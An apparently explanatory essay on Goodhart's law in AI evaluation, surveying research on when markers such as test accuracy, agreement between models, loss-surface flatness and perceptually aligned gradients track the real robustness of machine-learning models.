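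Independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that led to their paper, gave the example of an expert who judges research proposals. The expert's opinion is normally a good guide, but it could fail completely on a proposal written to manipulate the reader, and that failure would not resemble random noise.

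A test score also can't exceed 100%, so its error can't be infinite. With enough pressure, every candidate reaches the maximum and the score can't distinguish between them. None of the formulas above describe this case.

Gui and colleagues checked real sets of answers to problems with verifiable solutions, using 65 combinations of task and reward model. Choosing from more answers rarely backfired, and the only failures were in code generation. With 32 answers per question, though, the data barely cover the top 1% of scores. Researchers have measured clear rises and falls for reward models under heavier optimization pressure.

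Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong pressure, and that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't establish the first claim, since they cover particular combinations of goal and error that may not resemble any real system. The second is better supported, because Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of candidates can rule out a downturn at larger sizes. Still, an unknown breaking point doesn't make all optimisation harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its own model, that limited optimisation of a suitable proxy can improve on present performance even where unlimited optimisation would be disastrous.

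### Gaming and improvement

Besides choosing among existing models, developers can change a model to raise its score. Whether that makes the model more robust depends on whether the trait being scored causes robustness or only correlates with it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a software company that favours job applicants with many contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. Both can produce the same correlation, but an applicant who contributes more to get the job becomes more skilled only in the first case.

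"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" defines a scoring rule as encouraging improvement if the target property rises on average after people respond to the rule, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Changing a cause of the property can therefore be improvement, while changing something merely correlated with it is gaming. The paper also proves that a procedure for finding rules that encourage improvement could be used to discover which features cause which. Data on how often a marker and robustness occur together are generally not enough to establish whether one causes the other.

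A marker can still be a useful target even if it doesn't cause the property. In one of their examples, x causes y, y causes z, and the rule rewards only z. For an AI system, x might be the variety of wordings in the training data, y robustness to rewording, and z a test score. Changing z directly doesn't affect y. But if raising x and z together costs less than raising z alone, developers will do both, and y will improve. In their model, the gain in y is −C₁₂, where C₁₂ is the part of the cost that depends on changing both at once. Under the same scoring rule, robustness therefore rises by 0.5 if C₁₂ is −0.5 and falls by 0.5 if C₁₂ is 0.5.

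### Which scoring rules draw out useful effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator who sees only scores can get people to put in the right kind of effort. In their example, a student's grade combines a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework alone.

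Dishonest methods raise each score fastest, but the teacher can still make studying the best choice overall by how she weights the two scores. If each counts for half, an hour of studying is worth 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying is worth 1.5. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds works. If the dishonest methods added 5 points an hour instead of 3, they would be worth 2.5 at equal weights, and no other weights would make studying the best choice. The student could replace each hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same scores and have 12 minutes left over.

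Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If no mix of unwanted effort can match the scores from useful effort with less total effort, some weighted sum of the scores makes useful effort the best choice. More complicated rules don't help, as long as a higher score never counts against anyone.

More tests can help. Suppose the teacher adds a third piece of work, where an hour of studying again adds 2 points and an hour of cheating, by a method that works only on that piece, adds 5. With equal weights, studying is still worth 2 points an hour overall, while each form of cheating is worth only about 1.7. For AI systems, this favours combining tests whose scores would all rise with one real improvement but that each take a different trick to game. Three tests open to the same trick would be no better than one. The model also assumes that the evaluator knows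 how much each kind of effort raises each score, which is often untrue for a new AI system.

A stricter threshold can also encourage improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models manipulation as easier than improvement but usually less effective at raising a score. In the model, a company that expects manipulation sets a stricter threshold than one that doesn't, and more people choose improvement because manipulation is less likely to get them past it. The same approach would fail for a marker that easy manipulation can raise to its maximum.

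### What is the cheapest way to raise the marker?

These results lead to a practical test. Suppose a developer can raise a marker in several ways, and a unit of effort on method i raises the marker by aᵢ and the target property by bᵢ. A developer who cares only about the marker will use the method with the largest aᵢ. Each extra point on the marker then changes the property by bᵢ/aᵢ for that method, whatever the correlation was among earlier models. Predicting the effect of making a marker into a target therefore requires estimating how the easiest way to raise it would change the property.

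The heavy-tail results have a similar explanation, but it depends on probability rather than effort. When very large errors are more likely than very large goal values, a high score is more likely to come from a large error, so strong selection for high scores picks out cases with large errors.

A test might check whether a model still answers correctly when questions are reworded. If the rewordings are public, a developer might gain a point with one day of training on the answers, which adds nothing to robustness, or with five days of training on more varied language, which does. Past models may have gained their points through varied training, giving the test a good record as an indicator of robustness. Once buyers rely on the test, developers have a reason to train on the answers instead, because it is faster. If the evaluator writes new rewordings for every test, memorising old ones stops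 working, and varied training may become the fastest method left.

Knowing the easiest way to raise a marker can also show an evaluator which second marker to check. The easiest way to make an image classifier's output provably stable is to have it give every image the same label, so a certificate of robustness is informative only alongside accuracy. The easiest way to make a model sound confident is to instruct it to, which leaves the accuracy of its answers unchanged. In other cases, the only way to find out whether raising a marker also improves the underlying property is to raise it and measure the property, as Ganz and colleagues did when they trained classifiers to have aligned gradients.

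An evaluator can more safely use this test to reject a marker than to approve one. One easy way to produce the marker without the robustness it is supposed to indicate is enough to show that it is a poor target, but an evaluator who finds none may simply have searched less thoroughly than the training process will.

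## Comparing markers with robustness across many models

The most direct way to find out how often a marker and robustness occur together is to measure both on many trained models. Researchers then calculate the correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1, or its square, R². R² is the share of the variation in one measure that is accounted for by a straight line relating the two. An R² of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

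Studies that compare markers with robustness can reach different results depending on how they measure robustness. Some use accuracy after conditions change, and others use how much accuracy the model lost. A weak model can do well on the second measure because it has little accuracy to lose. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) therefore gives two scores to systems that predict how road users will move. The quality score compares a system's errors with those of a naive baseline that ignores the map and other vehicles. The stability score compares them with the same system's errors when there is no shift between training and testing. In a test on scenes with many irrelevant road users removed, the baseline had the lowest quality score, 1.00 against 1.85 to 3.10 for the four real systems, but a higher stability score than three of them.

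### Test accuracy and accuracy on new data

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with the same test accuracy varied much less in their accuracy on new data than older theory implied they could. They tested more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on images like those in their training data and on images from a different source.

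| Ordinary test images | New images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | A newly collected version (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | A newly collected version | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
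| Wildlife photos, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Photos from other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The lines are straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy with the function Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to move. The line then has the form

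$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})$$

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope b of 0.768 and an intercept a of −0.287 for CIFAR-10.2. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy should therefore get about 76% of the new images right, and one with 95% should get about 84%. Scores drop but the ranking mostly holds, as in the tests by Lunardi and colleagues with reworded benchmarks.

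Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which such lines appear. Each image is a list of d numbers, and the images of each of two classes form a round cloud of width σ. In the new data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α, their width changes by a factor γ, and a further shift of size β moves them in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

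$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one direction that matters to a given classifier, so the random part of the shift hardly affects any of the classifiers. An attacker's shift is not random in this way, because the attacker chooses its direction after seeing the model. Test accuracy can therefore be an excellent marker of accuracy under an accidental shift even though it is a poor marker of resistance to attack.

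The model also predicts that the linear relationship will no longer hold if the shift changes the pattern of variation in the data. With plain random noise added to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours. The new images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data and that stained and scanned its samples differently. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on these images. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

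### Effective robustness

If nearly all models lie on a line, a model's accuracy on new data mostly repeats what its ordinary accuracy already showed. Researchers who want to know whether a training method adds robustness of its own therefore measure how far a model is above the line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* called this distance effective robustness:

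$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{new accuracy} - \Phi\big(a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})\big)$$

Measured against the CIFAR-10.2 line, a model with 90% accuracy on the ordinary images and 80% on the new ones has an effective robustness of about 4 points. A model that scores 95% and 82% has an effective robustness of about −1.5 points. A buyer should still prefer the second model because it classifies more of the new images correctly. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher comparing training methods.

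Few of the changes that Miller and colleagues tried altered a network's effective robustness. Varying its size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line (R² = 0.99) but not off it. Training on other data first sometimes did move it off the line. Networks trained only on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training followed another line, closer to equal accuracy on old and new images. According to a separate study that they cite, pre-trained models gain accuracy but lose effective robustness as developers train them further for a specific task (fine-tuning).

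A model above the line may simply have been trained on data resembling the new images. Those images would then hardly be a distribution shift for this model, though they are for the others, and its advantage might disappear under a different shift. Checking this requires knowing the training data, which developers of commercial models often don't disclose.

### When the line bends or reverses

Test accuracy is a worse marker when models can score well by using a spurious feature, which is one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. If most cats in the training photos are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, a model can do well by looking at the background. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets. Each dataset had a majority group, such as indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and a minority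 group that either reversed this pattern or was just rare. The majority made up 90% of the ordinary data and 50% of the new data.

Plotting models' accuracy on the majority group against their accuracy on the minority group gave a curve, called a "moon shape". It was more curved when the spurious feature predicted the label better in the training data. In part of the range, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. For example, suppose the majority makes up 90% of the ordinary test data but only half of the new data. If one model gets 90% of the majority and 40% of the minority right, and another gets 96% and 30%, the second is more accurate on the ordinary data (89.4% versus 85%) but less accurate on the new data (63% versus 65%).

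*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a larger trade-off in a system that locates vehicles in images. Strengthening the link between colour and vehicle type in the training data from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy on trucks by 4.2% but lowered their detection score by 21% on test images without that link.

The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new data can also reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region was a spurious guide to what the image showed. They gave many of the training images wrong labels, with a noise rate of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised every training label, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on new data. This reversal required both the spurious feature and the memorised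 noise. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and it was weaker but still positive when the networks stopped short of memorising the noise.

Their explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the class. Each detail may have little influence, but a shift can move many of them at once. Suppose a linear classifier gives k irrelevant features a weight of 0.1 each, and the shift moves each feature by 1 on average in the harmful direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that none of the classifier's scores for correct answers exceeds 2. Their theorem then guarantees at least a 39% chance that the shift overturns a correct answer if k is 25, and at least a 99% chance if k is 40. More training data didn't help in their experiments, because at a fixed noise rate it also adds more wrong labels to memorise. Ordinary accuracy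 kept rising while accuracy on new data fell.

It is unclear how often this reversal happens outside experiments designed to produce it. Having half the labels subject to noise is extreme, although *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) had already reported reversals in real data. A single correlation can also hide a reversal. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared the accuracy of 56 image classifiers with how well they could be used to detect images unlike their training data. The two rose together up to an accuracy of about 76%, and most models in that range had been trained to resist attacks. Above that, detection got worse as accuracy improved, which the correlation across all the models did not show.

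### Agreement between models

Checking whether a line holds normally requires correct answers for the new data, which can be expensive to collect. Baek and colleagues found a marker that doesn't require those answers. They counted how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on ordinary data and on new data, using hundreds of networks and more than 20 distribution shifts.

Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. On Camelyon17, both fits were poor (R² = 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement). A hospital with several networks and a batch of unlabelled images could therefore plot the networks' agreement before relying on test scores. If the points form a line, the hospital can use it to estimate accuracy on the new images from ordinary test accuracy. Otherwise, the test scores are probably a poor guide.

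For the satellite images, the agreement line predicts about 55% for a model with 60% ordinary accuracy, and the true accuracy line gives 53%. Where agreement followed a line, the full method's estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. Estimates read directly off the agreement line can be less accurate. On CIFAR-10.2, where the two slopes differed significantly, the agreement line gives about 80% instead of 76% for a model with 90% ordinary accuracy. The slopes also matched only for neural networks, not for older kinds of classifier.

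Agreement between networks is misleading when they make the same mistakes. If they have all learned that an outdoor animal is a dog, they will agree that every outdoor cat is a dog. Liang and colleagues found that estimates based on agreement were systematically too high when the training data contained spurious features. Ordinary accuracy is also least trustworthy in those cases, so a buyer can't rely on agreement to reveal the problem.

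### Confounding by general capability

A marker can correlate with robustness across models only because more capable models have more of both, which makes general capability a confounder. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a strong correlation between task performance and consistency, so any marker that also improves with capability may have this problem.

A partial correlation estimates what remains between a marker m and robustness r among models of equal capability c:

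$$r_{mr\cdot c} = \frac{r_{mr} - r_{mc}\,r_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mc}^2)(1-r_{rc}^2)}}$$

Suppose the marker correlates at 0.80 with robustness and 0.90 with capability, and robustness correlates at 0.85 with capability. The partial correlation between the marker and robustness, controlling for capability, is then (0.80 − 0.765) / 0.23, or about 0.15. The 0.80 correlation is strong enough to make the marker useful to someone who knows nothing else about the models, but someone who already has their benchmark scores learns very little from it.

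The result is sensitive to small errors. If the correlation between marker and capability were 0.85 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.28, and if it were 0.95, it would be −0.05. Controlling for a poor measure of capability can also leave some of capability's influence in the result, where it looks like a direct link between the marker and robustness.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety, including robustness, mostly measure capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put them on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then used rank correlation to measure how similarly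 the capability score and each safety benchmark ordered the models. For image classifiers, they used ordinary ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

| Test of robustness | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photos that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| ANLI | Questions selected because they fooled earlier language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Questions with typos, swapped words and paraphrases | 0.66 |
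| AdvGLUE++ | Questions with stronger word changes | 0.46 |
| GCG | Computed text that gets a model to produce harmful content | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts people wrote for the same purpose | −0.31 |
| PGD | Pixel changes computed to fool the classifier | −0.42 |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts written by another model | −0.43 |

The tests with fixed questions or photos mostly ranked models by capability. Tests that use jailbreaks or computed attacks ranked them differently, and more capable models tended to do slightly worse. Scores on the ordinary questions from which AdvGLUE was made had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, so altering the words had not made AdvGLUE any more distinct from a normal test. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better AdvGLUE score and present it as progress on robustness. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and conclude that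 around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are open to it.

A gain can be real even when the correlation is high. If a larger model answers more of the altered questions correctly, its users benefit, but the score can't support a claim that the developer did something specifically for robustness. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since, as Ren and colleagues point out, random scores would also produce one.

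The choice of formula can create the same confusion. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated probabilities match its results, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that isolates the mismatch. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time has no mismatch, and neither does one that does the same at 90%, but this term is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

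Capability can also explain why model size, another marker, tracks robustness. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add 14 changes, such as snow, fog or a painted style, at increasing strengths. Among the more than 40 classifiers they tested, larger ones tended to lose less accuracy, but they were also more accurate on unaltered images. In the DeiT3 family of networks, the partial correlation between size and accuracy on altered images was −0.358 after controlling for accuracy on unaltered images. They conclude that better ordinary accuracy explains the advantage of larger models. The negative sign deserves less weight because they list only five DeiT3 sizes, and testing those five on more images doesn't add models.

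Model rankings in CNS-Bench also depended on how strongly the images were altered. One standard vision transformer beat the other architectures when the images were made to look slightly like paintings, but did worse than them when the effect was strong.

Controlling for capability also weakens the case for using one robustness test to predict another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) examined two families of language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It tested versions of each model saved during training on seven sets of sentence pairs from other sources, then removed the part of each score that ordinary accuracy predicted. The remaining scores on two test sets sometimes rose together and sometimes moved in opposite directions, and the pattern for the same two sets could differ between models. One model with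 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The study covers a single task and models that are now old.

### Flatness of the loss surface

Some researchers have looked for a marker inside the network. Training adjusts a network's weights w to lower its loss L, a measure of its errors on the training data. If small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, the network is in a flat region, and if they increase it a lot, the region is sharp. A common definition of sharpness takes the worst change ε up to some size ρ:

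$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w)$$

Sharpness is used as a marker in the hope that a solution that tolerates changes to its weights will also tolerate changes in its data. However, sharpness can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. For example, if the output depends on the product of two successive weights, weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as 10 and 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output by 10% in the first case and doubles it in the second. Adaptive versions of the measure correct for this by scaling each change to the size of the weight.

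*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur et al., 2019) compared more than 40 measures across thousands of image networks. Measures based on sharpness were among the best predictors of how well a network did on new examples from the same source. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) objected that averages hid failures, and found that no measure it tested was reliable in every setting. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger, more modern networks. Adaptive sharpness tracked training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), better than it tracked performance. In several cases, sharper networks made fewer errors under distribution shift, when they should have made more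 if low sharpness were a marker of robustness.

### How many models are enough

Correlations from small groups of models are very imprecise. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r over n independent models comes from

$$\tanh\!\left(\tanh^{-1}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For a correlation of 0.7 over ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.92, so the marker could be nearly useless or excellent. With 50 models, it runs from 0.52 to 0.82. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of −0.31 for human jailbreaks. The same formula, which is approximate for rank correlations, gives an interval of about −0.63 to 0.08, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

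Even a test of 50 models may be too small to show whether a weak marker works. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measured the share of test images that a radar-image classifier represented internally much as it did its training images. Across 50 trained instances, the correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.26 on one dataset, with an interval of about −0.02 to 0.50. The correlation was statistically significant on only one of the datasets.

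These intervals assume that the models are independent, but many share training data, a design or a common ancestor. Counting each of ten models five times would leave a correlation of 0.7 unchanged but narrow the interval to that for 50 models, without adding any information. Fine-tuned versions of one base model cause the same problem, although they are not exact copies. A large sample can also lack variety. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compares ordinary and shifted accuracy across 3,000 architectures, but all are vision transformers, so even a very precise correlation among them might not apply to other designs.

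Models that fail in the same way can make accuracy on familiar and new data appear correlated when it isn't. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained classifiers on Californian census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on other places. Some classifiers used the original tables, and others used a language model's numerical summaries of each row. In one comparison with Puerto Rico, about 62% of the classifiers using summaries predicted that everyone earned less than $50,000. These classifiers all had identical accuracies, so they fell on a single point on the plot and raised R² well above its value for the working models alone. They also appeared to be among the most accurate, because most people in the Puerto Rican data did earn less than $50,000.

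## Experiments that give a model the marker and then test its robustness

If existing models with a quality marker are also more robust, a shared cause such as general capability could explain both. To rule that out, researchers can train a model to have the marker without taking any other step known to produce robustness, and then attack it. If it resists the attacks better than an otherwise identical model that didn't get this training, something in the training made it more robust.

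Training for a marker usually changes several things about a network at once, and any of them could be responsible for a change in robustness. In research on image classifiers, training for meaningful gradients made networks more robust, but training them to rely on shape often didn't.

### Gradients that look like objects

A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. For each number, a researcher can calculate how fast a classifier's score for "dog" would rise if that number rose slightly. These sensitivities make up the input gradient, which can be displayed as a picture because it has one entry for each number in the photo. Changing the photo in many small steps that follow the gradient produces a recognisable dog only if the network has perceptually aligned gradients.

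Tsipras and colleagues first reported this trait in 2019, in networks that developers had adversarially trained by generating attacked images and teaching the network to classify them correctly. Kaur and colleagues also found it with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of an image. Their main network had trained on random noise instead of attacks, so the trait doesn't depend on having seen attacked images. Heavier noise, which makes a smoothed network more robust but less accurate, tended to produce one coherent object, while lighter noise produced scattered features.

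There is a plausible argument for the converse. People can describe what would have to change in a picture for it to show a dog, and unrelated changes don't fool them. Ganz and colleagues expected classifiers with a similar ability to be robust for the same reason.

### Training for the trait alone

Their method trains a network to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{CE}(f(x),y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g_t(x)\big)\Big)$$

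The first part, cross-entropy, penalises a low probability for the correct label y. In the second part, ∇ₓfₜ(x) is the gradient of the score for class t, gₜ(x) is a target for that gradient, and C is the number of classes. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and target point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Their lengths don't affect it, so a gradient of (3, 4) matches a target of (6, 8) perfectly. λ sets the weight of the second part. Training uses only ordinary photos.

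Nobody knows what the ideal gradients are, so Ganz and colleagues tried four sources of targets. Three of them subtract the current photo from a representative of the target class, which is either one arbitrary photo, the average of all the class's photos or the most similar photo in a sample from the class. The fourth uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. Such a model can estimate which changes would make a noisy image more like a typical photo, and which would make it more like a typical photo of a dog. By Bayes' rule, the difference is the part specific to dogs:

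$$\nabla_x \log p(\text{dog}\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid\text{dog}) - \nabla_x\log p(x)$$

They then tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, under two limits. The L∞ limit let the attacker change each number in the photo by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The L2 limit capped the square root of the sum of the squared changes at 0.5, with each number on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who used the full L∞ limit on every number would reach an L2 size of about 1.7, so the L∞ limit leaves more room. These are the results for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10:

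| Training | Ordinary photos | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients aligned to the most similar photo | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Gradients aligned to one photo | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients aligned to the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients aligned to a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
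| Adversarial training, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

The network aligned to the diffusion model classified more than half of the photos correctly under L2 attack, but it lost 15 points of ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training against L∞ attacks did better in all three columns, so it would have been the better choice for a developer who only wanted to make this network robust.

The result held for other designs and datasets, though its size varied. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, aligned gradients gave 65.96% accuracy under L2 attack, compared with 46.33% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they raised accuracy under L2 attack from 2.37% to 25.21%, but reached only 5.50% under L∞ attack. Aligned gradients also helped against attacks stronger than those used in adversarial training. When the L2 limit on CIFAR-10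 doubled to 1.0, the aligned network scored 30.43%, compared with 18.81% for the network trained against L2 attacks of size 0.5.

Ganz and colleagues also looked for a dose-response relationship by training networks with different values of λ. As λ rose, following the gradients produced images that looked more like the target class, and robustness rose too. A steady trend is harder to explain by luck than a single comparison. But a higher λ strengthens every effect of the second part of the loss, including any unrelated to how the gradients look.

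### Other effects of the same training

The main rival explanation is the size of the gradients. For a small change δ, the score changes by about ∇f · δ. If the attacker can change each number by at most ε, the largest possible effect is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} \nabla f\cdot\delta = \epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

As long as this approximation holds, a network with small gradients therefore resists small attacks, whatever its gradients look like. The loss above does not depend on gradient size, but training a network to match the targets could still shrink its gradients as a side effect.

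In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalised only the size of the gradients, again using only unattacked photos. On ImageNet, with an L∞ limit of 4 brightness levels, their network scored 51.58% under attack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. The small gradients also looked like the photos. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) had already found that a size penalty alone makes gradients look meaningful. When they created images by following each network's gradients, a separate classifier recognised the intended class in 80% of the penalised network's images and 59% of an ordinary network's. Small gradients could therefore produce both the look and the robustness, in which case the look would be a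 by-product.

Two other results suggest that gradient size may not be the whole explanation. First, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained networks to concentrate their gradients on the edges in an image, without directly penalising gradient size, and robustness improved significantly. Second, their size penalty failed in a network built with ReLU, a function with a sharp kink, whereas aligning gradients worked in a ResNet, a type of network that uses ReLU in its standard form. The second result is weak evidence because the experiments used different datasets and network sizes.

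Comparing the sources of targets doesn't settle the question either. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the diffusion targets gave 61.02% accuracy under L2 attack, and none of the simpler targets gave more than 15.47%. But Ganz and colleagues chose the best weight λ for each source, which was 3 for the diffusion targets and 0.1 for the others, so the most robust network had both better targets and 30 times the weight on them. A cleaner experiment would hold λ and gradient size fixed and replace the meaningful targets with meaningless ones.

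The training may also act as a regulariser, meaning that it steers the network away from needlessly complicated ways of fitting its data. Ganz and colleagues suggest this themselves, because the diffusion targets raised the vision transformer's accuracy on ordinary photos from 80.51% to 85.75%. The class-average targets show how it could happen. Let rₜ be the average photo of class t, and score each class by

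$$f_t(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-r_t\rVert^2$$

The gradient of this score is rₜ − x, which is exactly the target. The rule picks the class with the nearest average photo, so these targets pull the network towards a very simple classifier. That simplicity could make the network more robust even if nobody found its gradients meaningful.

A developer may not need to know which explanation is right to decide whether to use this training. But a buyer who sees meaningful gradients in an unfamiliar network needs to know, because its developer could have produced them in a way that leaves the network fragile.

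### Alignment peaks and then falls

Ganz and colleagues judged the trait by eye because they had no numerical measure of it. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, using an image-similarity score known to match human perception well. They trained ResNet-18 networks with three robustness methods at increasing strengths. With each method, alignment rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell.

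Past the peak, the networks also became less sensitive to changes that matter, and their ordinary accuracy dropped sharply. A network with a middling alignment score can therefore have too little robustness or too much. An evaluator can usually tell which by checking its ordinary accuracy.

Their explanation starts from the fact that realistic photos are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixels. They can be pictured as a thin surface in a much larger space, called the data manifold. Reshaping a dog's ear slightly moves a photo along the surface, while adding static moves it off. The gradient ∇f also has a part along the surface and a part off it, ∇f_off. If random noise has a tiny variance σ² in each number, the expected squared change in the score is σ²‖∇f‖², and the off-surface noise accounts for σ²‖∇f_off‖² of it. The off-surface share is

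$$\rho = \frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

The same fraction measures how far the gradient points off the surface. If a gradient has a length of 3 along the surface and 1 off it, ρ = 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, so static accounts for a tenth of the network's sensitivity to noise. For tiny random noise, having gradients along the surface and being relatively insensitive to static are therefore mathematically equivalent. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful when they lie along the part of the surface that distinguishes the classes.

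Because ρ is a ratio, the marker is limited in what it can show. If every gradient became ten times longer, ρ would stay the same, but a small change to the photo would move the score ten times as far. The result also concerns random noise, not changes chosen by an attacker.

The rise and fall has a similar explanation. Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction. Classifying realistic photos doesn't require sensitivity to static, so the network can lose that first with little effect on its accuracy, and its gradients become more meaningful. Stronger training then reduces its sensitivity to the features that separate one class from another.

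### Changing the gradients but not the predictions

A developer can also alter the gradients of a finished network directly. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function h(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+h(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

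Adding h to every score changes each score's gradient by ∇h but leaves the predictions and the robustness exactly the same. The developer of a fragile network could choose h so that the gradient for "dog" looks like a dog. Meaningful gradients therefore do not show that a network is robust.

An evaluator can get around this trick by subtracting one class's gradient from another's, which cancels ∇h, or by using the gradients of the probabilities. Ganz and colleagues judged images made by maximising a class's probability, so a shared function could not have affected their results. But Srinivas and Fleuret show that gradients of the loss can also be misleading. Adding a ripple such as 0.001 sin(1,000,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 1,000.

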